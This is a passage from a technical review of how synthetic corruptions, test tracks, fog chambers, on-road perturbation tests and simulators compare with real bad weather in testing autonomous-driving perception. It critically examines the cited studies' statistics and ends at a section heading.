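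The ACDC paper reports that only 1,346 of 10,000 labelled segmentation images from BDD100K, a large collection of driving videos, showed fog, rain, snow or night, and only 23 of those showed fog. Paek and colleagues' comparison of datasets lists rain but no fog or snow for nuScenes, and none of the three for Waymo and KITTI. *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection* (Mohamed and Huang, 2026) calls the shortage of labelled real fog data a significant bottleneck.

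Researchers cannot control when bad weather occurs. Duthon, Colomb and Bernardin (2020), in *Fog Classification by Their Droplet Size Distributions*, point out that fog is random and the densest fogs are rare. Different kinds of fog seldom occur in the same place, and the instruments that measure fog have to be close to the road where the car is driving. For snow, Paek and colleagues went to Gangwon, the province with South Korea's highest annual snowfall.

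Severe weather can also block the sensors. After Paek and colleagues had driven for five minutes in heavy snow, it covered the front of their sensors, and the front camera and LiDAR collected little information about the road. A model that fails on such data fails because the sensors are covered, which a wiper or heater might fix, and falling snow alone might have caused much less trouble.

As a result, a dataset's "fog" may consist mostly of light fog. ACDC sorts its images by condition and not by visibility in metres, so an engineer cannot learn from a score on its fog images whether the model still works at a visibility of 50 m.

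### Do artificial corruptions predict results in real weather?

*Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (Agnihotri, Schader et al., 2025) compared artificial and real tests directly, using segmentation models trained on Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes from Germany and neighbouring countries in ordinary weather. The models ranged from U-Net (2015) to InternImage (2023). In the artificial test, they processed Cityscapes images with each of the 15 ImageNet-C corruptions, all at severity level 3 because earlier work had found level 1 too weak and level 5 too strong. In the real test, they processed ACDC's images.

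Each model thus has an artificial score x and a real score y, both in mIoU. The Pearson correlation r measures how closely the pairs follow a straight line:

r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √[Σ(x − x̄)² · Σ(y − ȳ)²]

Here x̄ and ȳ are the averages over all models. A value of 1 means the points lie exactly on a rising line, and 0 means no linear relationship. The last column of the table converts each correlation into the chance that, of two models, the one with the higher artificial score also has the higher real score. Random guessing would be right 50 percent of the time. The conversion assumes that the scores follow a two-dimensional bell curve.

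| Artificial test | Real test | Correlation | Chance of ranking two models correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of all 15 corruptions | All of ACDC | 0.759 | 77% |
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 | 83% |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 | 74% |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 | 61% |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 | 59% |

Artificial snow was a good guide to real snow, even though they look different to a person. Artificial fog was a poor guide to real fog, and one likely reason is that it does not account for distance. Artificial frost, which lays a picture of ice crystals over the image, was a better guide to real fog. The brightness corruption makes images lighter, so its weak result for night is less surprising.

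The fog and night correlations are also uncertain. Agnihotri and colleagues list 26 combinations of architecture and backbone (the part of a network that extracts features) for Cityscapes. If each combination is treated as one data point, the 95 percent confidence interval for fog runs from about −0.04 to 0.65, so there may be no relationship. The interval for snow is about 0.72 to 0.94.

Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that artificial corruptions are a reliable substitute for real ones when comparing models, and that researchers do not need to collect images in bad weather for this purpose. The overall correlation partly supports the first claim. But the models span eight years, and newer models tend to do better on every test. The correlation would probably be lower among a few recent models with similar scores, which are what a carmaker actually has to choose between. The study also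 doesn't report how well scores on unaltered Cityscapes images predict scores on ACDC. If they predict ACDC scores as well as the scores on corrupted images do, the corruptions add nothing to the ranking.

Even a perfect correlation would not predict how often a model fails. Suppose three models score 70, 60 and 50 in artificial snow. If they score 50, 40 and 30 in real snow, the correlation is 1. If they score 65, 64 and 63, it is also 1. The ranking is right in both cases, but in the first every model scores 20 points lower in real snow, while in the second the weakest model scores 13 points higher. To find out how many pedestrians a model will miss, an engineer has to test it on real pedestrians in snow of measured intensity and know how often it snows that hard.

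Training on bad-weather images can also change which model ranks higher. HRNet, a segmentation model, has an mIoU of 80.4 percent on Cityscapes. According to *ACDC*, the Cityscapes-trained version scores 35.3 percent on the bad-weather images, while the older RefineNet scores 43.7 percent. When both models train on ACDC, HRNet scores 75.0 percent and RefineNet 65.3 percent. A corruption test on models trained only in clear weather could therefore favour the wrong architecture for a car whose perception model will also be trained on bad weather.

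*SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* (2025), a larger benchmark of 76 segmentation models and 61 detectors, repeats the claim that artificial corruptions can stand in for real changes in the data. It compares artificial with real conditions for segmentation but tests the detectors only on artificial corruptions, so it cannot show whether the claim also holds for detecting cars and pedestrians.

### Detectors trained only on clear days

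In *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026) tested how well detectors work in real weather that was absent from their training data. They trained five detectors on 12,424 clear daytime images from BDD100K, then tested them on 3,563 other clear BDD100K images and on ACDC images of fog, rain, snow and night. The score is mAP at an overlap threshold of 0.5, averaged over cars, buses, trucks and people. Losses are percentages of each detector's clear-weather score.

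| Detector | Clear-weather mAP | Loss in fog | Loss in rain | Loss in snow | Loss at night |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8n | 0.60 | 0% | 29% | 24% | 58% |
| YOLOv8m | 0.67 | 0.2% | 25% | 23% | 53% |
| YOLO11m | 0.68 | 0% | 24% | 24% | 54% |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.56 | 0% | 19% | 16% | 50% |
| DETR | 0.28 | 3% | 35% | 24% | 63% |

All five detectors became 9 to 13 percent worse at detecting people in fog, but the average scores make fog appear harmless. YOLO11m's higher scores on buses and trucks offset its loss on people, with its bus score rising from 0.62 to 0.69. Buses count for a quarter of the average score, even though the fog images contain only 23 of them. The researchers also set any negative loss to zero, so the table does not show that YOLO11m's average score was slightly higher in fog than in clear weather.

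Small numbers distort the night result in the opposite direction. YOLO11m's score for trucks fell by 91 percent, but the night images contain only 22 trucks. Its score fell by 22 percent for the 2,000 cars and 35 percent for the 829 people. Averaging only cars and people gives a night loss of 27 percent, about half the figure in the table. This is probably a better estimate, though the loss is still serious.

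Mahin and colleagues attribute the losses entirely to weather and darkness. But the detectors were also tested on a different dataset, with other streets and cameras, and some of them might have scored lower on ACDC even on a clear day. ACDC includes 1,503 labelled images taken in normal conditions, which could have provided a baseline. It is also unclear which images the rain result is based on, because the study lists 1,661 rain images and ACDC has only about 1,000.

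Faster R-CNN kept the largest share of its clear-weather score, 80 percent on average, and was also the most robust in Pettersen and Zhu's test with artificial weather. But YOLO11m had a higher average score in bad conditions, at 0.51 against 0.45. Someone who chose the detector with the smallest percentage loss would therefore have chosen one that detects less in the same weather.

The study also measured whether the detectors' confidence matched their accuracy. For the three YOLO models, the average gap was about 2 percentage points or less in all conditions. For DETR it was 44 points in clear weather and 58 at night, so its confidence values would be of little use to a car for detecting poor sensing.

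### Rain towers and the distance of reliable detection

On a test track, researchers can repeat the same approach to the same object in dry weather and in rain. The Virginia Smart Roads have a stretch of more than 200 m where towers 10 m apart spray water from above. *Perception Characteristics Distance* (Jiang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) used this stretch to create SensorRainFall, a set of 1,231 labelled camera images. The images show a red saloon and a pedestrian dummy from 4 to 250 m away as a car drives towards them. The conditions were a clear day, a rainy day, a rainy night, and a rainy night with streetlights.

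*Perception Characteristics Distance* gives a rainfall rate of 64 mm per hour, but its supplement gives nominal rates of 20 and 40 mm per hour. *Investigation of ADAS/ADS Sensor and System Response to Rainfall Rate*, Cowan and Stowe's technical report on the track tests, gives measured averages of 21 and 40 mm per hour. The lower figures are more credible because they come from the measurements, but it is unclear which of the two rates applies to the images.

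Jiang and colleagues propose a measure in metres, the perception characteristics distance (PCD). For each image, they multiply the detector's confidence by the IoU of its box and the true box. The result, y, is high only if the detector is both confident and accurate. They fit a smooth curve to y over distance, find the distances at which the scatter around the curve changes, and estimate the standard deviation within each stretch. The PCD is then the farthest distance x at which y is likely enough to exceed a threshold:

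PCD = max { x : P(y > y*) > p* }

The tester chooses the quality threshold y* and the required probability p*. Suppose y* is 0.5 and a detector's scores at 40 m average 0.6 with a standard deviation of 0.1. The chance of exceeding the threshold is then 84 percent. If the scores at 60 m average 0.55 with a standard deviation of 0.2, the chance at that distance is 60 percent. The detector passes at both distances if p* is 0.5, but only at 40 m if p* is 0.8.

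Jiang and colleagues assume a bell curve at each distance, so when p* is 0.5, a distance passes if the average exceeds y*, however large the scatter. They use this setting in their main example of a safe operating range, although the PCD was meant to measure unreliability. The PCD is also defined as the farthest distance that passes, even if the detector fails at some nearer distance. It could therefore miss dips like those in the stop-sign tests by Vassilev and colleagues, where recognition sometimes rose, fell and rose again as the car approached.

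To compare detectors, the researchers average the PCD over a range of values for both thresholds. The table gives these averages in metres, first for the saloon and then for the dummy. None of the detectors had extra training on the track images.

| Detector | Clear day | Rainy day | Rainy night | Rainy night with streetlights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deformable DETR | 105 / 25 | 57 / 19 | 4 / 5 | 5 / 4 |
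| Grounding DINO | 93 / 22 | 87 / 13 | 30 / 14 | 34 / 10 |
| DyHead | 71 / 22 | 66 / 21 | 22 / 10 | 37 / 6 |
| YOLOX | 73 / 14 | 52 / 8 | 24 / 6 | 32 / 3 |
| GLIP | 60 / 27 | 43 / 35 | 37 / 24 | 34 / 14 |

Daytime rain shortened the average detection distance for the saloon by 7 percent with Grounding DINO and DyHead, but by 45 percent with Deformable DETR. The detector that performed best on a clear day performed worst on a rainy night. Five segmentation models did even worse with the dummy, and their average detection distance was zero on a rainy night without streetlights. These distances are averages over lenient and strict thresholds, so they cannot be compared directly with a stopping distance.

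The tests did not include a clear night, so they cannot show whether the large drop from a rainy day to a rainy night came mostly from darkness or from headlights reflecting off wet surfaces. The dummy also wore a plastic poncho to keep it dry. Pilot tests showed that the poncho created a halo that made the dummy easier to see, so the team used it in dry runs too, which keeps the comparison with the wet runs fair. But a pedestrian in a dark coat would probably be harder to detect.

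The PCD and average precision ranked the same detector first in 11 of the 16 experiments. They differed for the saloon on a rainy night, where DyHead had the highest average precision but GLIP had the longest average distance, because its scores were steadier and it kept detecting the car from farther away. A distance is easier to apply to braking, and it depends less on how many distant images a test set contains. That was a problem here, since half of the dummy images from the rainy day were taken from more than 156 m away, compared with 106 m on the clear day.

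Cowan and Stowe measured how rain affected the range of the individual sensors on the same track. The LiDARs lost about 1 percent of their range for each millimetre of rain per hour. At 40 mm per hour, the radars lost about 20 percent of their range for the car and more for the dummy. Two ordinary cameras lost at least 60 percent, but a camera with detection software made for driver assistance lost only 20 percent. Cowan and Stowe suggest that the specialised software may explain the difference. If so, tests with general-purpose detectors may overstate how much rain affects production cars.

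Unlike these measurements, the American Automobile Association's tests of four complete cars in simulated rain included braking (AAA, *Effect of Environmental Factors on ADAS Sensor Performance*, 2021). In moderate to heavy simulated rain, the cars hit the target in 17 percent of the emergency-braking runs at 25 mph and 33 percent at 35 mph (Butcher, *AAA research reveals that heavy rain often defeats ADAS functions*, 2021). Such a test measures the result that matters, whether the car avoids a crash, but it cannot show whether a crash came from late detection, cautious software or wet brakes and tyres.

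### What Euro NCAP can test on a proving ground

Euro NCAP, which publishes safety ratings for new cars in Europe, added "robustness layers" to its crash-avoidance tests in 2026. A standard test uses exact speeds and positions in good conditions. A robustness layer changes one thing, such as the light or the angle of the other car, to check that the car being tested also performs well when conditions differ from the standard test.

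In *Effect of the Robustness Layers Defined by Euro NCAP*, Perez, Aparicio and colleagues measured how these changes affect sensors. They mounted a production camera and radar on a saloon, used robots to drive it towards another car, and tracked both cars by satellite positioning to within 2 cm. They compared the sensors' readings with the true position at distances of up to 150 m.

A proving ground can reproduce darkness, roadside clutter, and changes in the other car's speed, acceleration, position and heading. Euro NCAP leaves rain, fog, dirt, ice and humidity to field data from public roads, so the study did not test them. It also left out unusual-looking targets. Proving grounds use soft replicas, but sensors are trained to recognise real cars and pedestrians, so a sensor might fail to recognise a replica with an unusual shape or colour even if it would recognise the real thing.

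Darkness had the largest effect, making the camera detect the other car less often and misjudge its distance and speed. A change in the other car's heading also made the camera miss it more often beyond 100 m. The radar, which emits its own signal, was hardly affected by any layer. When the other car crossed from the side, neither sensor detected it early enough for the effect of the layers to be judged, because both had a narrow forward view.

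Perez and colleagues conclude that carmakers can meet most of the new requirements by adjusting the control software, without buying better sensors. That may be true of the conditions they tested. But they also expect, from earlier research, that weather and unusual targets will significantly affect perception, and Euro NCAP assesses these layers with field data. Field data have the same weakness as the road datasets, because a carmaker can drive for months without encountering dense fog, and the fog one carmaker encounters will differ from another's.

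### How close chamber fog is to natural fog

Fog chambers let researchers test without waiting for natural fog. Li et al. and Bijelic et al. tested their LiDARs in the chamber at Clermont-Ferrand, which is 31 m long and 5.5 m wide. Half of it is a greenhouse, so tests can take place in daylight or under a dark cover. Nozzles spray water at high pressure, and the operators can hold visibility steady in 10 m steps between 10 and 100 m or let the fog thin out during a test. Li et al. let visibility rise from 10 m to more than 300 m, which covers many fog densities in a single run.

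Two fogs with the same visibility can still differ in the size of their droplets. Duthon and colleagues give a formula that links the extinction coefficient β to the mass of water in the air, W, and the effective droplet diameter, D:

β = 3W / (ρ · D)

Here ρ is the density of water. At a visibility of 50 m, β is about 0.06 per metre. Fog with 0.005 mm droplets then contains 0.1 grams of water per cubic metre of air, and fog with 0.02 mm droplets contains 0.4 grams. A camera loses the same contrast in both fogs, but the second has four times as much water that could settle on a lens or radar cover. Droplet size also affects how strongly fog weakens the light outside the visible range that some sensors use.

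The chamber makes two kinds of fog. Tap water produces droplets mostly 0.5 to 1 micrometres in size, and demineralised water adds a second group of about 7 to 10 micrometres. Duthon and colleagues compared more than 12,000 measurements of these droplets with published data on natural fog. The two artificial fogs differed clearly from each other. Both fell within the natural range but covered only part of it, and the researchers recommend adding larger droplets.

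The missing part matters most for advection fog, which forms when moist air drifts over a colder surface, as it does on many coasts. In a standard model of this fog, droplets too large for the chamber's instrument to measure cause more than 90 percent of the light loss. Duthon and colleagues therefore class both of their fogs as radiation fog, which forms over land on clear nights. *Benchmarking Image Sensors Under Adverse Weather Conditions for Autonomous Driving* (2019), which tested cameras in the same chamber, calls the fog with the larger droplets "advection fog", so a reader could wrongly take its results as evidence about sea fog.

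These comparisons cover only droplets, and a detector might still behave differently in natural and artificial fog. Natural fog is often patchy, extends for hundreds of metres and has a bright or dark sky above it. A 31 m chamber is too short to place a car 80 m away in moderate fog, as a driver on a main road would meet it. *SynFog* (2024) used a glass box 1.5 m long to check computer-generated fog against photographs of physical fog. This check can confirm that the software models light correctly, but the physical fog came from an atomiser, so a comparison with natural fog is still missing.

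### Drop size, wind and spray

Researchers have also checked whether the drops in artificial rain resemble those in real rain. *REHEARSE-3D* (2025) describes a dataset with targets 10 to 112 m away in rain and fog. The team recorded the rain's intensity and drop sizes, the wind and the visibility. They compared their artificial rain with real rain data and with the Marshall–Palmer distribution, a standard formula for how many drops of each size fall at a given rate. According to *Rain Validation*, which explains these checks, a disdrometer (an instrument that measures the size and speed of drops) does not give suitable readings of the intensity of artificial rain, so the team calculated the volume of water from the measured drop sizes instead. Two test sites that both report 40 mm per hour may therefore have different rain, especially if they measured it differently.

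Each test site leaves out some part of real driving. The indoor hall at Ingolstadt in Germany, which *Safe Autonomous Driving in Adverse Weather* (2023) used, can produce rain of 16 to 98 mm per hour over an area of 50 by 4 m and control the drop size. However, the sensors in that study stood still, so the tests did not reproduce the extra rain that a moving car collects on its windscreen. *The Rain Test Domain* presents an outdoor plant that wets 600 square metres, but natural wind can shift the rain. *An Investigation of ADAS Camera Performance Degradation* (2024) used rain in a wind tunnel, which reproduces the airflow around a moving car but not the road ahead of it.

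| Setting | What testers can control | What is missing or uncontrolled |
|---|---|---|
| Drives in natural weather | Route and time of day | Repeatable weather, a steady supply of severe weather |
| Virginia rain towers | Rainfall rate, lighting, speed, target and distance | Other traffic and its spray, steady wind |
| Ingolstadt hall | Rainfall rate, drop size, visibility | Long distances, wind, traffic |
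| Clermont-Ferrand fog chamber | Visibility, two ranges of droplet size | Large droplets, distances beyond about 30 m, wind, traffic |
| Wind tunnel | Rain and airflow | A real road scene |
| Euro NCAP proving-ground tests | Darkness, clutter, movement of the other car | Rain, fog, dirt and ice |

The track tests in Virginia used a single moving car, so they measured the effect of falling rain but not of spray from other vehicles. This is their most important omission for motorway driving. A lorry on a wet road throws up a cloud of dirty water that can hide the vehicles ahead and coat the sensors of the car behind, even after the rain has stopped. A camera that lost 20 percent of its range in these tests could lose far more behind a lorry at the same rainfall rate.

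## Tests on a moving car with altered sensor data

Engineers can drive a real car in ordinary weather and corrupt its sensor data before the data reaches the driving software. This lets them simulate conditions that rain towers and fog chambers can't produce. The car steers by the corrupted data, so the test shows whether a perception error changes how the car drives.

### From recorded data to a moving car

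Testing usually starts with open-loop tests on recorded drives. In a closed-loop test, the software's outputs steer the car and so change the sensor data the software receives next.

| Test | What is real | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded data | Sensor recordings, driving software | Errors in the model's output |
| Simulation (software in the loop) | Driving software | How errors change a simulated drive |
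| Hardware in the loop | Driving software and the computer or other hardware | Whether the equipment keeps up |
| Vehicle in the loop | The car, and often the road | How errors change a physical drive |

These labels are loose. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) divides a test into six parts: the scene, the other road users, perception, localisation, the car's mechanics, and the computer with its control software. Each part can be real or simulated, so a real car can brake for a virtual pedestrian.

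The reality gap is the difference between results in simulated or altered data and results in the real world. A simulator that is too easy gives engineers false confidence because it hides failures that would occur on the road. Faults in the simulator also produce failures that no real car would have, and engineers waste time on them. Lambertenghi and colleagues reviewed 235 studies of the gap and found that only 61 used more than one kind of measure, such as sensor data and safety outcomes. Most therefore could not link a difference in the images to a difference in the driving.

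### How a small error takes a car out of its lane

Suppose a car is some distance from the middle of its lane. Each second, its steering corrects a share c of that offset, while perception errors push the car a further b metres to one side:

next offset = (1 − c) · current offset + b

If an error moves the car b metres sideways each second, and the car corrects a fraction c of its offset from the middle of the lane each second, the offset settles at b/c. With b at 0.1 m and c at 50 percent, the car settles 0.2 m from the middle. If fog hides the kerb and c falls to 5 percent, the same error leaves the car 2 m from the middle, which is out of the lane on most streets.

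Recorded data can reveal b but very little about c, because the recorded car stayed near the middle of the lane. Once a car drifts, its camera also captures a view that was rare in training, so the next steering error may be larger. *ZYT-World* (2026), which presents a simulator for closed-loop tests, cites these compounding errors as a reason not to rely on open-loop scores.

Averaging can also hide a single large error. The usual offline score for steering is the mean squared error (MSE), the average of the squared differences between two sets of steering angles. A slight bias of 0.1 radians in each of 100 images gives an MSE of 0.01. An error of 1 radian in one image and none in the other 99 gives the same MSE, but it is a sudden turn of the steering wheel by almost 60 degrees.

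### A Volkswagen driven on corrupted data

The most direct comparison of offline and on-road results comes from *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026). Lambertenghi, Weil and Stocco tested 72 corruptions, 41 for cameras and 31 for LiDAR, on recorded data, on the car's computer and on the moving car. The car, a full-size Volkswagen Passat, drove at 20 km/h on a 450 m public street with a 30 km/h limit. The street had three curves and no lane markings, and parked cars partly blocked the lane.

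The car ran two driving systems in separate tests. The first was a small neural network based on DAVE-2, a research model that turns a camera image directly into a steering command. The researchers trained the small network on 150 drives along the same street. The second was Autoware Mini, which removes the ground from the LiDAR point cloud, groups the remaining points into clusters, draws a box around each cluster and plans a path around the boxes.

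To keep up with the sensors on the moving car, a corruption could take at most 33 milliseconds per camera image or 200 per LiDAR point cloud. Of the 72 corruptions, 56 were fast enough, 36 for the camera and 20 for LiDAR. Artificial camera fog took 288 milliseconds per image and falling rain about 40, so neither ran on the road. The six detailed LiDAR models of snow, rain and fog were also too slow, and one snow model took 36 seconds per point cloud.

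The researchers therefore wrote simpler LiDAR weather, in which a point at distance d survives with probability

P = e^(−αd)

and false points appear close to the car. The coefficient α sets the severity. By this formula, a number plate and a tyre at the same distance lose points at the same rate. In the Clermont-Ferrand fog chamber, the lasers detected the plate first, so the simple version removes too many bright points or too few dark ones.

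Each road test began at the strongest level and moved to a weaker one after a failure. At the strongest level, 15 of the 36 camera corruptions and 16 of the 20 LiDAR corruptions made the car fail. With the camera model, the steering sometimes swung so wildly at the start that the drive could not begin, and on other drives the car turned too little or too much. With LiDAR, most failures were collisions with obstacles such as parked cars. Six LiDAR corruptions, including the simplified rain and fog, caused failures even at the weakest of three levels. (The paper's text and its results table number the LiDAR levels in opposite directions, but only the table's order fits a procedure that starts with the strongest.)

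### Where the offline scores misled

The table compares offline scores with results on the road. The camera score is the mean squared error (MSE) in steering, averaged over five levels. The LiDAR score is the share of the original boxes that the system still found, averaged over three levels.

| Corruption | Offline score | Result on the road |
|---|---|---|
| Camera: snowflakes | 2.66 | Failed at levels 2 to 5 |
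| Camera: raindrops | 0.80 | Completed the route at level 5 |
| Camera: JPEG compression | 0.35 | Turned too sharply at levels 3 to 5 |
| Camera: glass blur | 0.23 | Turned too sharply at levels 3 to 5 |
| Camera: snow | 0.21 | Completed the route at level 5 |
| Camera: high-pass filter | 0.10 | Collided at level 5, after 96% of the route |
| LiDAR: narrower field of view | 38% | Completed at level 1, collided at 2 and 3 |
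| LiDAR: random thinning | 74% | Completed the route at level 3 |
| LiDAR: impulse noise | 96% | Failed at all three levels |
| LiDAR: noise on objects only | 97% | Collided at all three levels |

JPEG compression and glass blur had small effects in offline tests but made the car leave its path. Raindrops had a larger offline effect but did not stop the car. The two kinds of artificial snow had opposite results, so saying that a system "passes in snow" means little without saying how the snow was made.

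Brief gaps in detection may explain why a LiDAR system that found 97 percent of the boxes still hit something. The researchers saw vehicles vanish from the system's view and reappear a few frames later, which kept the planner from settling on a path. The LiDAR delivered five point clouds a second, or 300 in a one-minute drive. A system that misses a parked car in 18 of them still detects it 94 percent of the time. Single misses might do no harm, but 18 in a row would hide the car from the planner for 20 m of driving.

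The road measurements cannot confirm this explanation. Detection of vehicles within 5 m never fell below 94 percent, but that figure covers only drives that did not fail.

To test how well offline scores predicted failure, Lambertenghi and colleagues used Spearman's correlation, which compares rankings instead of scores. The correlation was 0.56 between the camera model's steering error and its failure rate, and 0.40 between lost LiDAR boxes and failure rate. Offline tests can therefore help rank corruptions by how often they cause failure, but only roughly.

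The study also reports that none of the five worst camera cases offline were among the five worst on the road. This is weaker evidence than it appears. The 119 road tests covered about as many combinations of corruption and level, so most combinations had one drive and a failure rate of either 0 or 100 percent. In the results table, 36 camera combinations tie for worst, so any choice of five is arbitrary. With only one drive for most combinations, chance may also have decided some results.

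Stopping after a success may also have hidden failures. An overlay of detected edges is one of the study's examples of a corruption that had a large offline effect but did not stop the car. But its offline effect was greatest at the lower levels, which the study never tested on the car because it had completed the route at level 5.

Failures also clustered at a few places, such as the curves midway along the street. A corruption that the car handled here might make it fail on a road with a sharper bend.

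### Training on corrupted images, then driving in real weather

The researchers then fine-tuned the camera model, training it further from its existing state. They added one corrupted copy of each training image, choosing the type and strength of corruption at random. The car then drove the full street three times with each version of the model in each of five real conditions.

| Real condition | Routes completed before fine-tuning | Routes completed after fine-tuning |
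|---|---|---|
| Ordinary weather | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Wet road | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Mud on the windscreen | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Sun glare | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Raindrops | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

In the four difficult conditions, the original model completed 1 of 12 drives and the fine-tuned model completed all 12, even though many of the crude corruptions used in fine-tuning do not resemble weather. The fine-tuned model also stayed slightly closer to the reference path in ordinary weather, with an average deviation of 1.02 m, compared with 1.18 m for the original.

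Some of the gain may have come from the extra training itself. The study did not include a model given the same amount of extra training on clean images, so it cannot separate the two effects. If the drives were independent and equally difficult, twelve successes would support only a completion rate of at least 78 percent, with 95 percent confidence. All the drives took place on the street where the model had trained, and none was in fog or snow.

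The drives in real weather also provide a check on the artificial corruptions. Artificial glare stopped the original model at levels 3 to 5, and real glare stopped it every time. Real raindrops stopped it on all three drives, after 35 to 61 percent of the route, but artificial raindrops did not stop it even at the highest level. The real-weather route was longer and had one more curve, which may explain part of the difference. Still, a team that had tested only artificial raindrops would have overestimated how well the model handled real ones.

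The failure rates are weak evidence of how commercial cars would perform. The camera network has eight main layers and no second sensor to correct it, and the LiDAR system groups points by simple geometry instead of using a trained detector. A production system with several sensors and better tracking might withstand many of these corruptions. However, the corruption tests simulated weather only in the sensor data, so the tyres kept their normal grip and other drivers could see as usual.

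### How far simulators agree

Simulators can repeat such drives thousands of times, but the choice of simulator can change the result. In *Benchmarking Image Perturbations for Testing Automated Driving Assistance Systems*, Lambertenghi, Leonhard and Stocco (2025) tested DAVE-2 models on ten roads in two simulators, Udacity and Donkey Car, using 32 kinds of image corruption at five levels each. The last column of the table adds the later result from the Volkswagen, obtained with an extended version of the same software library.

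| Corruption | Drives completed in Udacity | Drives completed in Donkey Car | Volkswagen on the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snow | 30% | 96% | Completed at level 5 |
| False colours | 24% | 82% | Failed at levels 3 to 5 |
| JPEG compression | 66% | 98% | Failed at levels 3 to 5 |
| Black rectangles | 84% | 66% | Failed at levels 3 to 5 |
| Changed contrast | 90% | 52% | Completed at level 5 |

The fog effect was too slow to use on the real car. In simulation, the car completed 54 percent of drives with fog in Udacity and 90 percent in Donkey Car. The researchers suggest that much of the difference comes from the simulators' physics. Udacity moves the car through friction at the wheels, while Donkey Car calculates its new position directly from the steering and throttle commands.

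Across the two studies, 25 corruptions are directly comparable. Eight of them made the Volkswagen fail at the strongest level. In Udacity, the car completed an average of 67 percent of drives with those eight and 82 percent with the other 17. In Donkey Car, the averages were 85 and 92 percent. The simulated cars tended to do worse with the corruptions that made the Volkswagen fail, but neither simulator reliably predicted the effect of any single corruption. The studies trained separate models, so the mismatch may not be due to the simulators alone.

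Fine-tuning on corrupted images also helped in simulation. The share of roads completed rose from 14 to 57 percent in the Udacity simulator's built-in fog, and from 42 to 78 percent in its rain. The paper also reports a rise from 5 to 85 percent under a dark sky, but the 5 is probably a misprint for 50, since the other percentages correspond to 14 roads and the paper lists seven failures before fine-tuning. Steering became less smooth in most simulated weather but mostly smoother on the real street.

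The software library behind both studies has since added moving weather effects. *PerturbationDrive* (Leonhard, Lambertenghi and Stocco, 2026) describes rain and snow taken from video clips and laid over the camera image, and drops that cling to a simulated lens and slide down it. These drops resemble a wet lens more closely than drops that jump to new places in every frame, but the overlays are still image filters that ignore distance. For the static corruptions, three people set the intensity scale by increasing each effect until they could no longer tell how to drive. The strongest level is just below that point, which excludes tests they found impossible, but the scale has no physical units.

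### Requiring several simulators to fail

Counting only failures that occur in several simulators can filter out false alarms. In *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco (2025) built MultiSim, which searches for roads that make a lane-keeping system fail in two simulators. They then repeated each failing test five times in a third simulator and considered the failure valid if the car failed every time.

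On average, 70 percent of MultiSim's failures were valid, compared with 65 percent for an older method that searches in two simulators separately and then compares the results, and 47 percent for a search in one simulator. But to count as valid, a failure from the single-simulator search had to recur in two other simulators, while one from MultiSim had to recur in only one. If a failure had a 69 percent chance of recurring in each new simulator, it would have a 48 percent chance of recurring in two. The extra check alone could therefore account for nearly all of the difference between MultiSim and the single-simulator search.

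The results also depended on which two simulators were paired. With BeamNG and Donkey Car, 98 to 99 percent of failures were valid for two driving models, but only 25 percent were for a third. When two simulators agree on a failure, a fault in one of them is a less likely cause, but all three simulators may share a simplification, such as a dry road in sunny weather.

In *SimFusion*, Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues (2026) paired a fast, simple simulator with a slow, detailed one to save time. They trained a classifier to predict when the two would agree. Tests run in the fast simulator when the classifier predicts agreement, and in the slow one otherwise. When they first ran 592 traffic scenarios in both, the simulators agreed on 78.5 percent of scenarios for Autoware Mini and 62.3 percent for FrenetiX, a motion planner.

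Those percentages overstate how well the fast simulator finds failures, because nearly all the agreement was on safe drives. Only 1.7 percent of scenarios produced a failure in both simulators. If two simulators each failed on a different tenth of the scenarios, they would still agree on 80 percent of them with no failures in common.

The combined method still found 2.1 times as many failures as the detailed simulator alone in the same time, with 31 percent fewer detailed runs. But it missed some failures. Sorokin and colleagues used the detailed simulator to rerun a sample of tests that had run only in the fast one and passed. This time, 20 percent of the tests for an emergency-braking scenario and 16 percent of those for FrenetiX failed.

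The saving would probably be smaller for bad weather. In the Autoware tests, the fast simulator gave the driving system the true positions of all obstacles, so fog could not hide any of them. Any test of perception in fog would have to run in the detailed simulator. The study varied traffic rather than weather, and it used the detailed simulator as its reference instead of a real car.

### Simulated failures repeated on a track

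In an older experiment, *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) used a real car as the reference for simulated tests. They built a detailed digital copy of a test track in California, then simulated a car turning right at a junction while a pedestrian crossed, hesitated and walked on. The car came too close to the pedestrian in 2 percent of 1,294 simulated tests. The researchers then repeated seven of the tests on the track, using a Lincoln saloon running the Apollo driving software and a dummy on a motorised platform.

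Tests that were unsafe in simulation were also unsafe in 5 of 8 runs on the track (62.5 percent), including one collision. Tests that were safe in simulation were also safe in 14 of 15 runs (93.3 percent). The simulator was useful for choosing what to test, since the tests that were unsafe in simulation were much more likely to be unsafe on the track. But the 62.5 percent figure comes from only eight runs of two test cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 24 to 91 percent.

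Individual distances in the simulator and on the track matched poorly. In one test the simulated car came no closer than 5.85 m to the pedestrian, but in one run on the track the distance fell to 1.94 m. Both distances are measured from the centre of the car, 2.1 m behind its front bumper. The researchers also replayed four track runs in the simulator with the pedestrian's recorded timing. At the worst moment, the real and simulated paths still differed by about 5 to 11 on a measure that combines distance in metres and time in seconds. Repeated simulations of the same run differed by about 1 to 4.

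Perception caused the collision, because the software lost the pedestrian for at least a second. Four of the other five unsafe runs came from planning errors, such as switching between yielding and going first, and one came from a wrong prediction. About eight people took half a day to set up, and around 25 runs took another half day. At that rate, track tests can check a simulator's most important findings but cannot replace the simulator's search for failures. The experiment did not vary the weather, so the 62.5 percent figure may not apply to failures in simulated fog.

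### Bad weather from generative models

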